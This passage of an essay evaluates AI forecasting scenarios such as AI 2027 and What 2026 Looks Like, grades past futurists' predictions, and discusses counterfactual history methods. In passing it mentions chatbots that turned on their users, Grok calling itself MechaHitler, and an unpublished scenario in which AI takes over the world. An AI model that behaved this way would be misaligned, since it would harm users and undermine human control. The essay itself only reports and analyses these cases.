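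The AI 2027 site also had a misleading graph, which showed past AI systems lying close to a steep curve. Some of the authors later added new systems to the graph and presented the curve as the scenario's prediction. titotal found that the model had not produced the curve, so comparing new systems with it did not test the model. Lifland said the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, and after plotting real runs of the model he agreed that it didn't represent them.

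titotal's broader complaint was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that has neither strong theory behind it nor a good match with past data. The AI Futures Project replied that such decisions can't wait. Someone who is deciding whether to go to law school is already betting on how long legal careers will last, and ignoring AI amounts to betting that it is far off. In their words, "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is right as long as people remember how much of the model is vibes. The 10 percent per doubling was a guess, and a guess can look much more solid once it is part of a computer simulation.

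The model's errors damage the story less than the long dispute suggests, because the model didn't determine the story's date. For the same reason, the model gave that date less independent support than a reader who saw the two together would have assumed.

Lifland's newer model gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90 percent, but it gives 2027 a lower probability than the earlier model did, mainly because it assumes AI speeds up research less in the years before it can automate coding. It also states the premise about diminishing returns that Good left unstated in 1965. In the model, making AI software ten times more efficient takes β tenfold increases in the total research done so far. The more efficient software is better at choosing which experiments to run, which raises research effort by M tenfold increases. If companies get no new chips, there is an intelligence explosion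 when M is greater than β. If β is 2, for example, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes a hundred times as much accumulated research, so an explosion requires that gain to raise research effort more than a hundredfold. Lifland estimates β from the history of AI since roughly 2012, and M partly from surveys about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones. Both estimates are shaky, but critics can say which one they think is wrong.

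### Three other designs

In August 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario by himself called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He wrote it year by year, treating each finished year as settled before starting the next. This keeps the story consistent, but an early mistake affects everything after it. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the scenario as a lower-effort attempt that got many things wrong but was still surprisingly successful.

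The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wanted to help officials prepare for several futures at once. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* contains five scenarios, which run from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, and some of them have more than one ending. The Centre for Future Generations also published its method:

1. The team listed 25 factors that could change important policy decisions, and cut them to nine that were fairly independent of one another, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
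2. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds.
3. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types.
4. They wrote up each type year by year, and revised the drafts with comments from a group of 20 experts.

This procedure forces the writers to consider combinations they might never have thought of, but the third step still depends heavily on judgement. For example, the team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI had already automated AI research, which removes 128 of the 512 worlds. That rule is questionable, since governments have raced to build many weapons that couldn't improve themselves. The team also left out worlds in which powerful models are free for anyone to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because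 it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought such worlds unlikely. So the number of scenarios with some feature doesn't show how likely that feature is. The team considered giving probabilities but decided against it because it wanted officials to take each future seriously.

The first drafts assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. After some of the experts suggested a long standoff instead, the team wrote both endings. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts, and the team used AI 2027's compute forecast as one of its upper limits, so agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than agreement between independent projects would be.

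The third design is a plan. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction". It starts on a path much like AI 2027's, which would lead to superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay this until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the United States makes good choices, but everyone else has to act as they really might, including by cheating.

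Because of this rule, the authors have to give China a reason to sign an agreement on AI, which is that it shares many American worries and is also behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. They also have to assume that China cheats. They estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to reach a dangerous intelligence explosion. This sets one of the plan's deadlines, since the two countries must finish making AI safe before a hidden project could catch up.

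A story written under this rule is an argument about what would follow if the United States chose well, not a prediction of whether it will. Readers can dispute the argument step by step, for instance by asking whether inspectors could find so many chips. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo sees the plan as a minimum standard, so that people can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome at least as good.

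### Scenario scrutiny

AI 2040 is also written as a story in order to test the policies it proposes. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains this practice, called scenario scrutiny. Someone with a proposal writes a plausible story in which governments or companies adopt it and it makes the world better. At every step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story could gain by acting differently. If the proposal works only when a rival country ignores an obvious chance to cheat, the story should show this.

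Retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI is a simple example. Suppose office workers retrain as electricians, as workers changed trades after earlier waves of automation. The AI that replaced them can also do research on robots. If that research produces a good robot electrician three years later, the workers have to move again, perhaps to jobs where customers insist on a human. The writer then has to say how many such jobs there are, which the slogan "retrain workers" leaves out.

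The best evidence for the method comes from the authors' drafting. They wanted the United States and China in their scenario to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. But they noticed that neither country could check that the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and the discovery also changed their real-world policy priorities. The authors had missed the gap until they wrote the events in order, though an arms control specialist would probably have spotted it without a story.

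Their example about liability law, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, is less convincing. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to choose between using a system that may be misaligned and losing its lead to a rival two months behind, and the authors can't see how liability would help. But this scenario already assumes that the race is the main problem. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, liability could help much more. The authors accept this, and say that writing the story at least shows where the disagreement lies.

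They also accept that a plausible story in which a policy succeeds doesn't make the policy good, though it is a warning sign if nobody can write one. It is also hard to show in a story which parts the author is sure of, and a story takes longer to read than a list of principles. They think the biggest danger may be fixating on one future, partly because events that are easy to imagine seem more likely, so they recommend checking a policy against several scenarios.

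One commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that leaders often don't follow incentives, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. Kokotajlo replied that he doesn't assume they do. A plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally, as long as its author argues that the president probably will do so in the way the plan requires. This works for predictable irrationality but is less useful for erratic decisions, which nobody can argue for in advance. For those, a writer might do better to roll dice, as with other surprises.

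Another commenter pointed out that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide, who can overrule them, and who will comply without being forced. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A found one such assumption. In the story, presidential candidates propose more and more drastic measures on AI, yet the government never takes over the AI companies, although the reader thinks it has the legal power and strong political reasons to do so. He argues that a government frightened enough of superintelligence to make a deal with China would hardly leave it in private hands. Answering him would require describing what happens after a takeover, including whether China would still sign the deal.

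## How accurate have speculative writers been?

Enough time has passed to check many older predictions, and several people have counted how many came true. Others have started doing the same for Kokotajlo's two scenarios. The hit rates range from below 5 percent to above 50 percent, partly because some writers were much more accurate than others and partly because the people counting used different rules.

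### Why the scores are hard to compare

Many predictions are too vague to grade with confidence. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would arrive "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". He was right if the first satellite, launched eight years later, counts as space travel. But the same passage imagines a frail aunt who has retired to the Moon, so he probably meant travel for ordinary people, and in that case he was wrong. Arb Research, a small consultancy, marked the prediction wrong for this reason, while one of its readers thought it was right.

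A score also depends on which predictions someone makes and counts. The economist Bryan Caplan reported that he had won all 23 of his settled bets. He had mostly bet against people who made rash claims, so his record is good evidence that he can spot a rash claim, but little evidence that he can predict what will change. He was also a bit lucky, since he had bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left in January 2020. A futurist who makes 500 bold predictions can look accurate by advertising only the 20 that came true.

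Fame makes speculative writers look more accurate than they were. Suppose a thousand writers each make five independent predictions that are as likely to come true as not. About 31 of them (1,000 ÷ 2⁵) will get all five right by luck, and those are the writers people will remember.

Most counts also lack a comparison with a naive forecast, such as "things will stay much as they are". Suppose a writer predicts ten big changes and four of them happen. Someone who predicted that none would happen would have a better hit rate, with six right, though the writer told us far more. Whether four out of ten is good depends on how likely the changes looked at the time. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, a writer picking at random would get four or more right only about 1.3 percent of the time. If each had a 40 percent chance, we should expect four. Hardly anyone wrote such probabilities down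 fifty years ago, so graders have to guess them in hindsight.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to get round the problem of fame by choosing people who were famous for something else. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and sceptics had asked how well past thinkers had predicted anything. He looked up the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, found Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein, and asked Arb to grade the predictions in their non-fiction. All three owed their fame to entertaining fiction. (Some selection may remain, because novelists whose futures soon looked ridiculous were perhaps less likely to stay famous.)

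Arb spent about eight weeks on the job. It collected 475 files, roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find that had some bearing on technology. Graders marked each one right, wrong, or ambiguous, which included near misses. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no existing trend behind it. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky's figures cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

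| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if ambiguous cases count as misses | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky left ambiguous cases out of his hit rates, which is generous because near misses are still misses. Counting all of them as misses is a little too strict, though, because some predictions couldn't be graded either way. The true hit rate is probably between the figures in the two columns.

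The difficult predictions, those rated 4 or 5, separate the three writers more clearly. Heinlein got almost none of them right, and some of his successes elsewhere were safe predictions, such as that there would be no time travel. Asimov got about half of the difficult ones right. In 1964 he correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

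Clarke did better on his difficult predictions than on all his predictions together, which is surprising if they really were harder. This may be chance, since there were only 24 difficult ones, but it is also hard for graders who know the outcome to judge how surprising something was beforehand. Karnofsky and Arb disagreed about one of Clarke's best predictions. In 1964, Clarke said that satellites would let people reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and that in perhaps fifty years someone could do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Arb lowered the prediction's difficulty rating to 3, which took it out of the difficult group. Karnofsky thought it was more impressive than any of the predictions rated 4 that stayed in the strictest group.

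He judges the three mediocre overall but not hopeless. He thinks they were mostly making offhand guesses, whereas recent forecasts of advanced AI draw on surveys of researchers, thousands of hours of analysis and explicit probabilities. He argues that we should take these forecasts seriously even if they turn out no better than Asimov's.

This record is good evidence that long-range prediction isn't worthless, but it is a much weaker reason to trust any particular forecast about AI. Hardly any of the predictions that Arb graded name a year, a technology and a level of performance, and vague predictions are easier to get right. Asimov's best predictions also concern single devices and missions. A machine that took over scientific research would be a far bigger change, and we can't infer from his success with phones that predictions of such changes come true half the time. Thousands of hours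 of analysis also don't help much if the forecast still depends mainly on one guessed number.

### People who predict for a living

Professional futurists have done no better than the novelists, and by some counts much worse. Karnofsky describes a 2002 paper that judged about 45 percent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90 to 95 percent sure of their forecasts, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that badly calibrated people can still have interesting ideas that are reasonably likely to be right. That is true, but a reader who has to act on a forecast also needs to know how likely it is to be right, because a plan that makes sense at 90 percent may be foolish at 45.

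The record of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects exponential progress in almost every field, shows how much measured accuracy depends on the grading rules. Two projects graded predictions he made in 1999. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. Both counts include "weakly true" predictions as true. Kurzweil does far worse if we grade only what he literally wrote. By that standard, about four of 59 predictions on a Wikipedia list came true, although Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, had cited the list as evidence of 86 percent accuracy. On a similarly strict reading, about 10 percent of the predictions in *Futurewise* (1998), by the trend forecaster Patrick Dixon, came true, as did about 3 percent of those in the first part of the physicist Michio Kaku's *Visions* (1997).

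Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly modest, such as the wide use of cochlear implants by 2019. His bold predictions tended to fail because he extended a trend without looking closely at its causes. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. The actual rate was about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing unusually early deaths, a source of progress that eventually runs out.

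People who knew one subject very well seem to have done better. In the 1990s, Microsoft executives wrote memos foreseeing that the web browser would become a platform for other software and could matter more than any operating system. Steve Yegge, a programmer, made nine predictions about the software business in 2004, and about half came true as written. The executives and Yegge also reviewed their past mistakes, which few futurists do. But people remember these examples because they were right, which is the selection bias Karnofsky wanted to avoid. Experts have also been wrong, as when Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's next chief executive, dismissed the iPhone.

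Among the essayists who put dates on AI itself, Good was clearly wrong with his guess of 1978, and the ultraintelligent machine he thought likely by the end of the twentieth century didn't appear either. Vinge could still be right, because his window runs until 2030. A scenario that describes every year along the way is much more useful to anyone who wants to learn something before the final date.

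### *What 2026 Looks Like*, five years on

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the last year it covers is now nearly over. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded its first three years on Arb's scales. Of 35 predictions, 19 were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. (The evaluation gives the last two totals as eight and six because of an addition error.) The share that were right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. Accuracy normally falls as a story gets further from the date of writing. The evaluation reports an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2, against 0.82 for Asimov, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo only about three.

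The grader spent about an hour on the predictions, worked mostly from intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who published AI 2027 with Kokotajlo a few weeks later, so the grading is not quite independent. It also differs in places from Clara Collier's view in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), an interview in which she and Kokotajlo went through the scenario together. Kokotajlo had written that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. The 2025 grading lists this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier told him that companies had trained some bigger models that year, and he agreed. Whether the prediction was right depends on how much bigger a model has to be to count as substantially bigger.

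The main hits and misses look like this:

| What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023: revenue is high enough to cover training costs within a year or so | Right |
| 2024: the United States and China fight over chips, using export controls | Right, but the controls began in late 2022 |
| 2024: new factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong; most were late and the shortage got worse |
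| 2024: excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
| 2025: AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | Happened in 2022, with opponents who didn't know they faced an AI |
| 2025: progress comes from letting models work for longer before they answer | Right |
| 2026: AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right |
| 2026: hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Right, and probably too low |
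| 2026: AI censorship and propaganda divide the internet into four territories | Wrong, as far as anyone can tell |

Kokotajlo was most impressively right about the order of the technical steps. He expected models that predicted text to become chatbots, which would then write notes to themselves while working on a problem. After that, developers would combine several models that called on one another and checked each other's work. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was each time, and had been rather lucky with the exact years.

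He was wrong about how companies would get there. He expected them to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead. He also thought people would want an assistant that could play video games with them. He now says he should have done a rough calculation, because processing video is very expensive and the feature would bring in little extra revenue. The outcome he predicted would have prepared readers well for 2026, but investors who also believed his account of how companies would reach it would have backed the wrong ones.

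The propaganda prediction is the largest miss, and Kokotajlo mostly accepts that it was wrong. In his story, the Mormons build a separate "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, payments and news. In reality, Elon Musk bought Twitter and many left-wing users stayed. But Kokotajlo also says the effect of automated propaganda could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he predicted, because the people who run the bots don't publish their results. One reader of the interview argued that he was right if flattering chatbots and recommendation systems count as propaganda, but a prediction that can be defended by changing its meaning was too vague.

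Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "He got it all right", and then lists three exceptions: the date of the chip controls, the date of the Diplomacy result, and the propaganda. Scott Alexander had a reason to be generous, because he was introducing a new scenario that he had helped to write. In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce a scenario they had written that year that was as detailed as his and more accurate. The challenge is fair, but the lack of rival scenarios makes it harder to judge how good his record is and to tell skill from luck.

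Kokotajlo never finished or published his story's 2027 installment, in which AI takes over the world. He expected a singularity between about 2027 and 2029. He later disclosed this because he thought many readers had found the published years plausible without noticing where they led, even though they believed such events were decades away. The grades therefore cover only the developments leading up to the events he cared most about. When Collier asked how much his record should increase her confidence in AI 2027, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that AI 2027 covers a shorter period but involves predicting more technological changes, including an intelligence explosion, which nobody has a track record of forecasting.

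### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

AI 2027 was famous before anyone could check its predictions, so its grades are more informative than those of an old scenario rediscovered because it came true. The first full set of grades, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, came out in early 2026 and covers only predictions about 2025. For measurable predictions, AI Futures Project calculated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario described. A multiplier of 1 means progress was on schedule.

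OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a company was worth $500 billion by June, about two months later. OpenAI had reached that figure by October, after about six months, so the multiplier for its valuation was roughly 2 ÷ 6, or one third.

The authors predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix problems in real software, would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power mostly grew on schedule, although the authors think nobody had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They are very unsure about this because companies disclose little about their training.

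Unusually, the predictions in AI 2027 can be compared with other forecasts. In a separate survey about 2025, respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. AI 2027 made much the same mistake about the benchmark, but seems to have predicted revenue more accurately.

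Overall, they put progress at about 65 percent of the speed they had described, with a range of 58 to 66 percent depending on the method of averaging. If they average the individual predictions instead, the mean is 75 percent and the median 84. This is because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. Suppose, with made-up figures, that those seven all ran at 1 and the other eight at 0.53. The average over all 15 would be

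(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.53) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.75.

But if computing power were one of five equally weighted categories, the average would be

(1 + 4 × 0.53) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.62.

The authors prefer to weight by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what companies can achieve with it. This is sensible, and since it makes their own scenario look worse, they are unlikely to have chosen it for a flattering result.

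To turn a multiplier into a date, we divide the scenario's waiting time by it. A milestone set for January 2027 was 21 months away when AI 2027 came out. At 0.65 it arrives after 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, and at 0.75 after 28. In the story, the AI systems go from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, so the two ends of that year move like this:

| Pace multiplier | January 2027 becomes | December 2027 becomes |
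|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the predicted date of superintelligence by well over a year. The calculation also assumes that a ratio measured over nine months will hold for several years. The authors doubt this because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. When they published the grades, Kokotajlo's own median for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

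Some of the individual multipliers depend on what the authors compare reality with. The length of coding task that AI systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their original model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Compared with the mistaken curve on the AI 2027 website, the same data give a multiplier of 0.66, which is also correct but doesn't test the model.

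Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research is behind schedule mainly because they lowered their figure for early 2025, so their figure for the end of that year is about the same as the one they originally gave for the scenario's starting point. The evidence for any such estimate is thin. In a randomised trial that METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI, but in a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed. An estimate based on such evidence could easily be wrong by half.

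The authors report that most of their predictions without numbers are on schedule, but they are grading their own work, which matters more here than for numerical predictions. Many of these predictions were good. They wrote that coding agents would start to change programming while general assistants struggled to find users, and by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of over $500 million. The authors acknowledge that other predictions were easy. Their account of how companies train a chatbot to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

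They also record some misses. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots turned on their users without provocation. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. They count this only as a "potential counterexample" because users had partly provoked it, though a stricter grader might well have called it a miss.

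One commenter objected that it no longer makes sense to speak of a leader, since different companies are ahead at different things. He also noted that companies now seem to release their best coding agents within a month or two, whereas he had understood AI 2027 to mean that OpenBrain would use its best system in secret for much longer. If he is right, this matters more than a few points on a benchmark, because much of the danger in the scenario comes from the public knowing so little about what OpenBrain has built.

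The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 are harder to meet. A leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI makes AI research 1.9 times as fast. In a typical run of the original model, AI systems would also succeed 80 percent of the time at coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. The authors doubt that even these results will settle whether the takeoff begins in 2027.

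## What can be learned from a past that did not happen?

We can check a dated scenario by waiting, but not an alternative history, because its events never take place. Yet people rely on claims about such events whenever they draw a causal lesson from the past. Suppose a minister says that export controls on chips have kept China behind in AI. Whether or not she notices, she is also claiming that China would now be closer to the lead without the controls, and nobody can observe that counterfactual.

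Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, observed that political scientists with only a few cases to study routinely test a supposed cause by imagining the case without it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades measuring how well experts predict, gives an example in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American conservatives said that Ronald Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said that the Soviet economy was failing anyway. Both claims depended on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, though they sounded like plain statements of fact.

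Tetlock describes counterfactual histories as imaginary control groups. In a drug trial, the control group shows what happens to similar people who don't take the drug. History has no such group, so historians have to reason about what would have happened otherwise.

An alternative history shows readers this reasoning. To turn her one sentence into a history, the minister would have to say which chips Chinese companies would have bought, what they would have trained on them, and whether Beijing would still have spent so much on its own chip factories. If she thinks it would have spent much less, the controls may have helped China in the long run, a possibility she didn't mention.

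### Six tests for a counterfactual

Tetlock and a colleague proposed six criteria for judging these arguments (Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*):

1. **Clarity.** The writer should say exactly what changes and which outcome is in question. "If Finland had avoided the Winter War of 1939" isn't clear enough, because Finland might have avoided it by giving up territory, and might still have sided with Germany later.
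2. **Conditions that fit together.** The assumptions must be compatible with one another and with the change. Suppose Richard Nixon had won in 1960 and, being more hawkish than John F. Kennedy, had bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A president that hawkish might also have made sure that the Bay of Pigs invasion succeeded in 1961, and then there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.
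3. **The smallest rewrite of history.** In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car took a wrong turn and stopped in front of his assassin. Keeping the car on its route changes far less than giving Napoleon missiles.
4. **Agreement with theory.** Anyone who says that Germany could have printed money in 1923 without raising prices has most of monetary economics to overturn.
5. **Agreement with statistics.** The claim that a fully democratic Germany would not have fought France in 1914 needs evidence that democracies rarely fight each other. Critics have questioned the samples and definitions behind that evidence.
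6. **Testable implications.** If land near railways rose in value because freight became cheap, then land near canals should have risen too, and a historian can check whether it did.

The philosopher Veli Virmajoki goes through the list in a University of Turku blog post, *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020). He accepts most of it but doubts that the third rule always holds. A far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, although it is harder to evaluate because there are few similar cases to compare it with. He also thinks we needn't explain how the change came about. If a car hits a wall at 100 kilometres an hour, we can say nobody would have been hurt at 40 without saying why the driver would have slowed down.

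He is right about the car if we only want to know whether speed caused the injuries. An alternative history also has to follow events after the change, including the other effects of whatever caused it. If the driver slowed down because the road was icy, the car might have skidded into a lorry instead.

Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed that every school of thought can produce counterfactuals that support it. Virmajoki accepts several theories and maps the histories that each one allows. This is a good way to find possibilities that a single theory would miss, but a reader who wants a probability still has to decide how much to trust each theory.

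### America without railways

The best-known attempt to put a number on an alternative history is *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), by the economic historian Robert Fogel. Many historians had treated railways as indispensable to American growth. Fogel compared the economy of 1890 with an imaginary 1890 in which farm goods could travel only by wagon, canal and natural waterway. The difference in cost is what economists call the social saving:

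saving = tons shipped × (cost per ton without railways − cost per ton with them).

To use invented figures, if farmers shipped 10 million tons by rail at $5 a ton, and the same journeys would have cost $8 a ton without railways, the railways saved $30 million. Fogel had to count more than freight charges. Water carriers often charged less than railways, but they were slower, lost more cargo and stopped when the canals froze, so merchants relying on them would have had to keep larger stocks.

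His estimate for farm goods was about 2.7 percent of the country's output in 1890. An economy growing 4 percent a year makes that up in about eight months.

The method has a useful bias towards overstating the loss, because it assumes that farmers would have shipped the same goods over the same distances at the higher price. In fact, they would have shipped less, farmed in different places and dug more canals, all of which would have reduced the loss. But the figure leaves out passengers, other freight and anything that railways changed besides the cost of transport, such as how people learned to run very large companies.

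Fogel also suggested that, without railways, Americans might have developed motor vehicles sooner. According to the University of Turku post, the social theorist Jon Elster objected that this undercuts Fogel's starting point of a world without railways. He asked why a theory of invention that allows for cars fifty years early wouldn't allow for railways too. The objection to the early cars is fair and illustrates the second criterion well. But the 2.7 percent doesn't depend on cars, since Fogel calculated it with wagons and boats that already existed.

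Fogel's approach also suggests that we should measure AI's contribution to the economy by how much more the work AI systems do would cost if people did it in the next best way, not by the total value of that work.

### An atomic bomb in the early 1930s

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, use a much bigger change to history to argue about AI. They suppose that the physics behind the atomic bomb was developed sooner, and that countries with enough resources had built bombs by the early 1930s. The Depression had caused mass unemployment, extremist parties were growing, and the League of Nations could not restrain aggressors. Hitler might have made nuclear weapons part of German rearmament, and Japan might have used them to dominate its region. Short, devastating nuclear wars could have followed. Alternatively, the danger might have frightened governments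 into a new kind of diplomacy that prevented a war on the scale of the Second World War.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen are confident only that history from the late 1930s onwards would have looked drastically different, and they don't choose between these outcomes. They conclude that a technology's effects depend on when it arrives and on the world it arrives in.

The case does badly on clarity because it doesn't specify who has the bomb. A world where only Britain has it would be very unlike one where five hostile powers do. The outcome, "drastically different", is also so broad that almost any history would fit it.

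The conditions don't fit together well either. By the paper's own dates, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first test bomb exploded in July 1945. That took about six and a half years, even with a wartime crash programme in the richest country in the world. Counting back the same time from the end of 1932 puts the discovery of fission in 1926, six years before the discovery of the neutron, the particle that sets off the reaction. The history of physics in the 1920s therefore has to change as well. The project also needs funding during the Depression, without a world war to justify the expense. The paper mentions the scientists whose flight from Nazi Germany strengthened Western research, but in 1932 they hadn't left yet. It also keeps Hitler's rise to power in 1933, although an atomic bomb in 1931 could easily have changed German politics.

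A much smaller change to history is to suppose that physicists had recognized fission in 1934. That year Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split some of the atoms, but thought they had made new elements. If they had understood the result, and building a bomb had then taken as long as it really did, the first one would have been ready around the end of 1940, when Germany had just defeated France and the United States was still at peace. This version is easier to argue about because the scientists, governments and alliances are all known. Its weak point is also easy to find, since work that started in 1934 might have gone much more slowly because no government was yet fighting for its survival.

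Virmajoki and Laakkonen offer no theory that would tell us whether early atomic bombs would have deterred wars or made them worse, and statistics can't settle the question because nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. But a historian could test both possibilities against the history of other weapons. In the Second World War, the main European armies had poison gas and hardly used it against each other in battle. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. If early atomic bombs had followed the same pattern, Chinese cities would have been in more danger than French ones. This evidence is thin, but it is more useful than only listing both outcomes.

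The case therefore fails most of the six tests. This matters less because the paper presents the exercise as a way to spark imagination and doesn't claim to know what would have happened. The case does show that the timing of a technology could matter a great deal. The paper also draws lessons from the real history of nuclear weapons, such as that international cooperation and shared governance of AI are essential. The 1930s story doesn't support this lesson over its rivals, since another writer could use it to argue that democracies must build every dangerous technology first.

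### Putting AI into several worlds

The more useful part of the paper is Virmajoki and Laakkonen's "dual approach". Planners write one set of scenarios about how AI might develop and a separate set about a setting AI might enter, such as the whole world or a single office. Then they "inject" each AI scenario into each setting and ask what happens. Four AI scenarios and five settings give 20 combinations.

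Their worked example is a tool that groups research papers by subject and finds connections between distant fields. Such a tool could suggest projects that nobody had thought of in a university that is already breaking down the barriers between departments, but even an excellent one would make little difference where departments keep to themselves. We can apply the same procedure to bolder scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which puts very fast AI progress into a world where the United States and China are bitter rivals. We could keep the progress and change the rivalry, or move the theft of OpenBrain's model into the middle of a global recession, and see which parts of the story still happen. If AI takes over in every setting, the politics matter less than *AI 2027* implies.

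Treating the two sets as independent is risky. An AI system that automates most office work will soon change the economy it was injected into, so a recession scenario written without it is out of date within a year or two. Virmajoki and Laakkonen accept that technology and society shape each other, but they don't say how to revise a setting once AI has begun to change it. The problem gets worse over their longest period, which starts 15 years from now.

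### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse change the speed of history rather than the date of one invention. Amodei had forecast that AI could compress decades of progress in biology into a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and technologies of the century after 1925 had arrived within ten years, while people thought and governments worked at their normal pace.

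The Cuban missile crisis shows what the arithmetic means. It lasted 13 days in October 1962. At ten times the speed,

13 days ÷ 10 = 1.3 days, or about 31 hours.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy took about four days to move from favouring an air strike to choosing a naval blockade. If events had moved ten times faster, he would have had less than ten hours. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and far riskier course.

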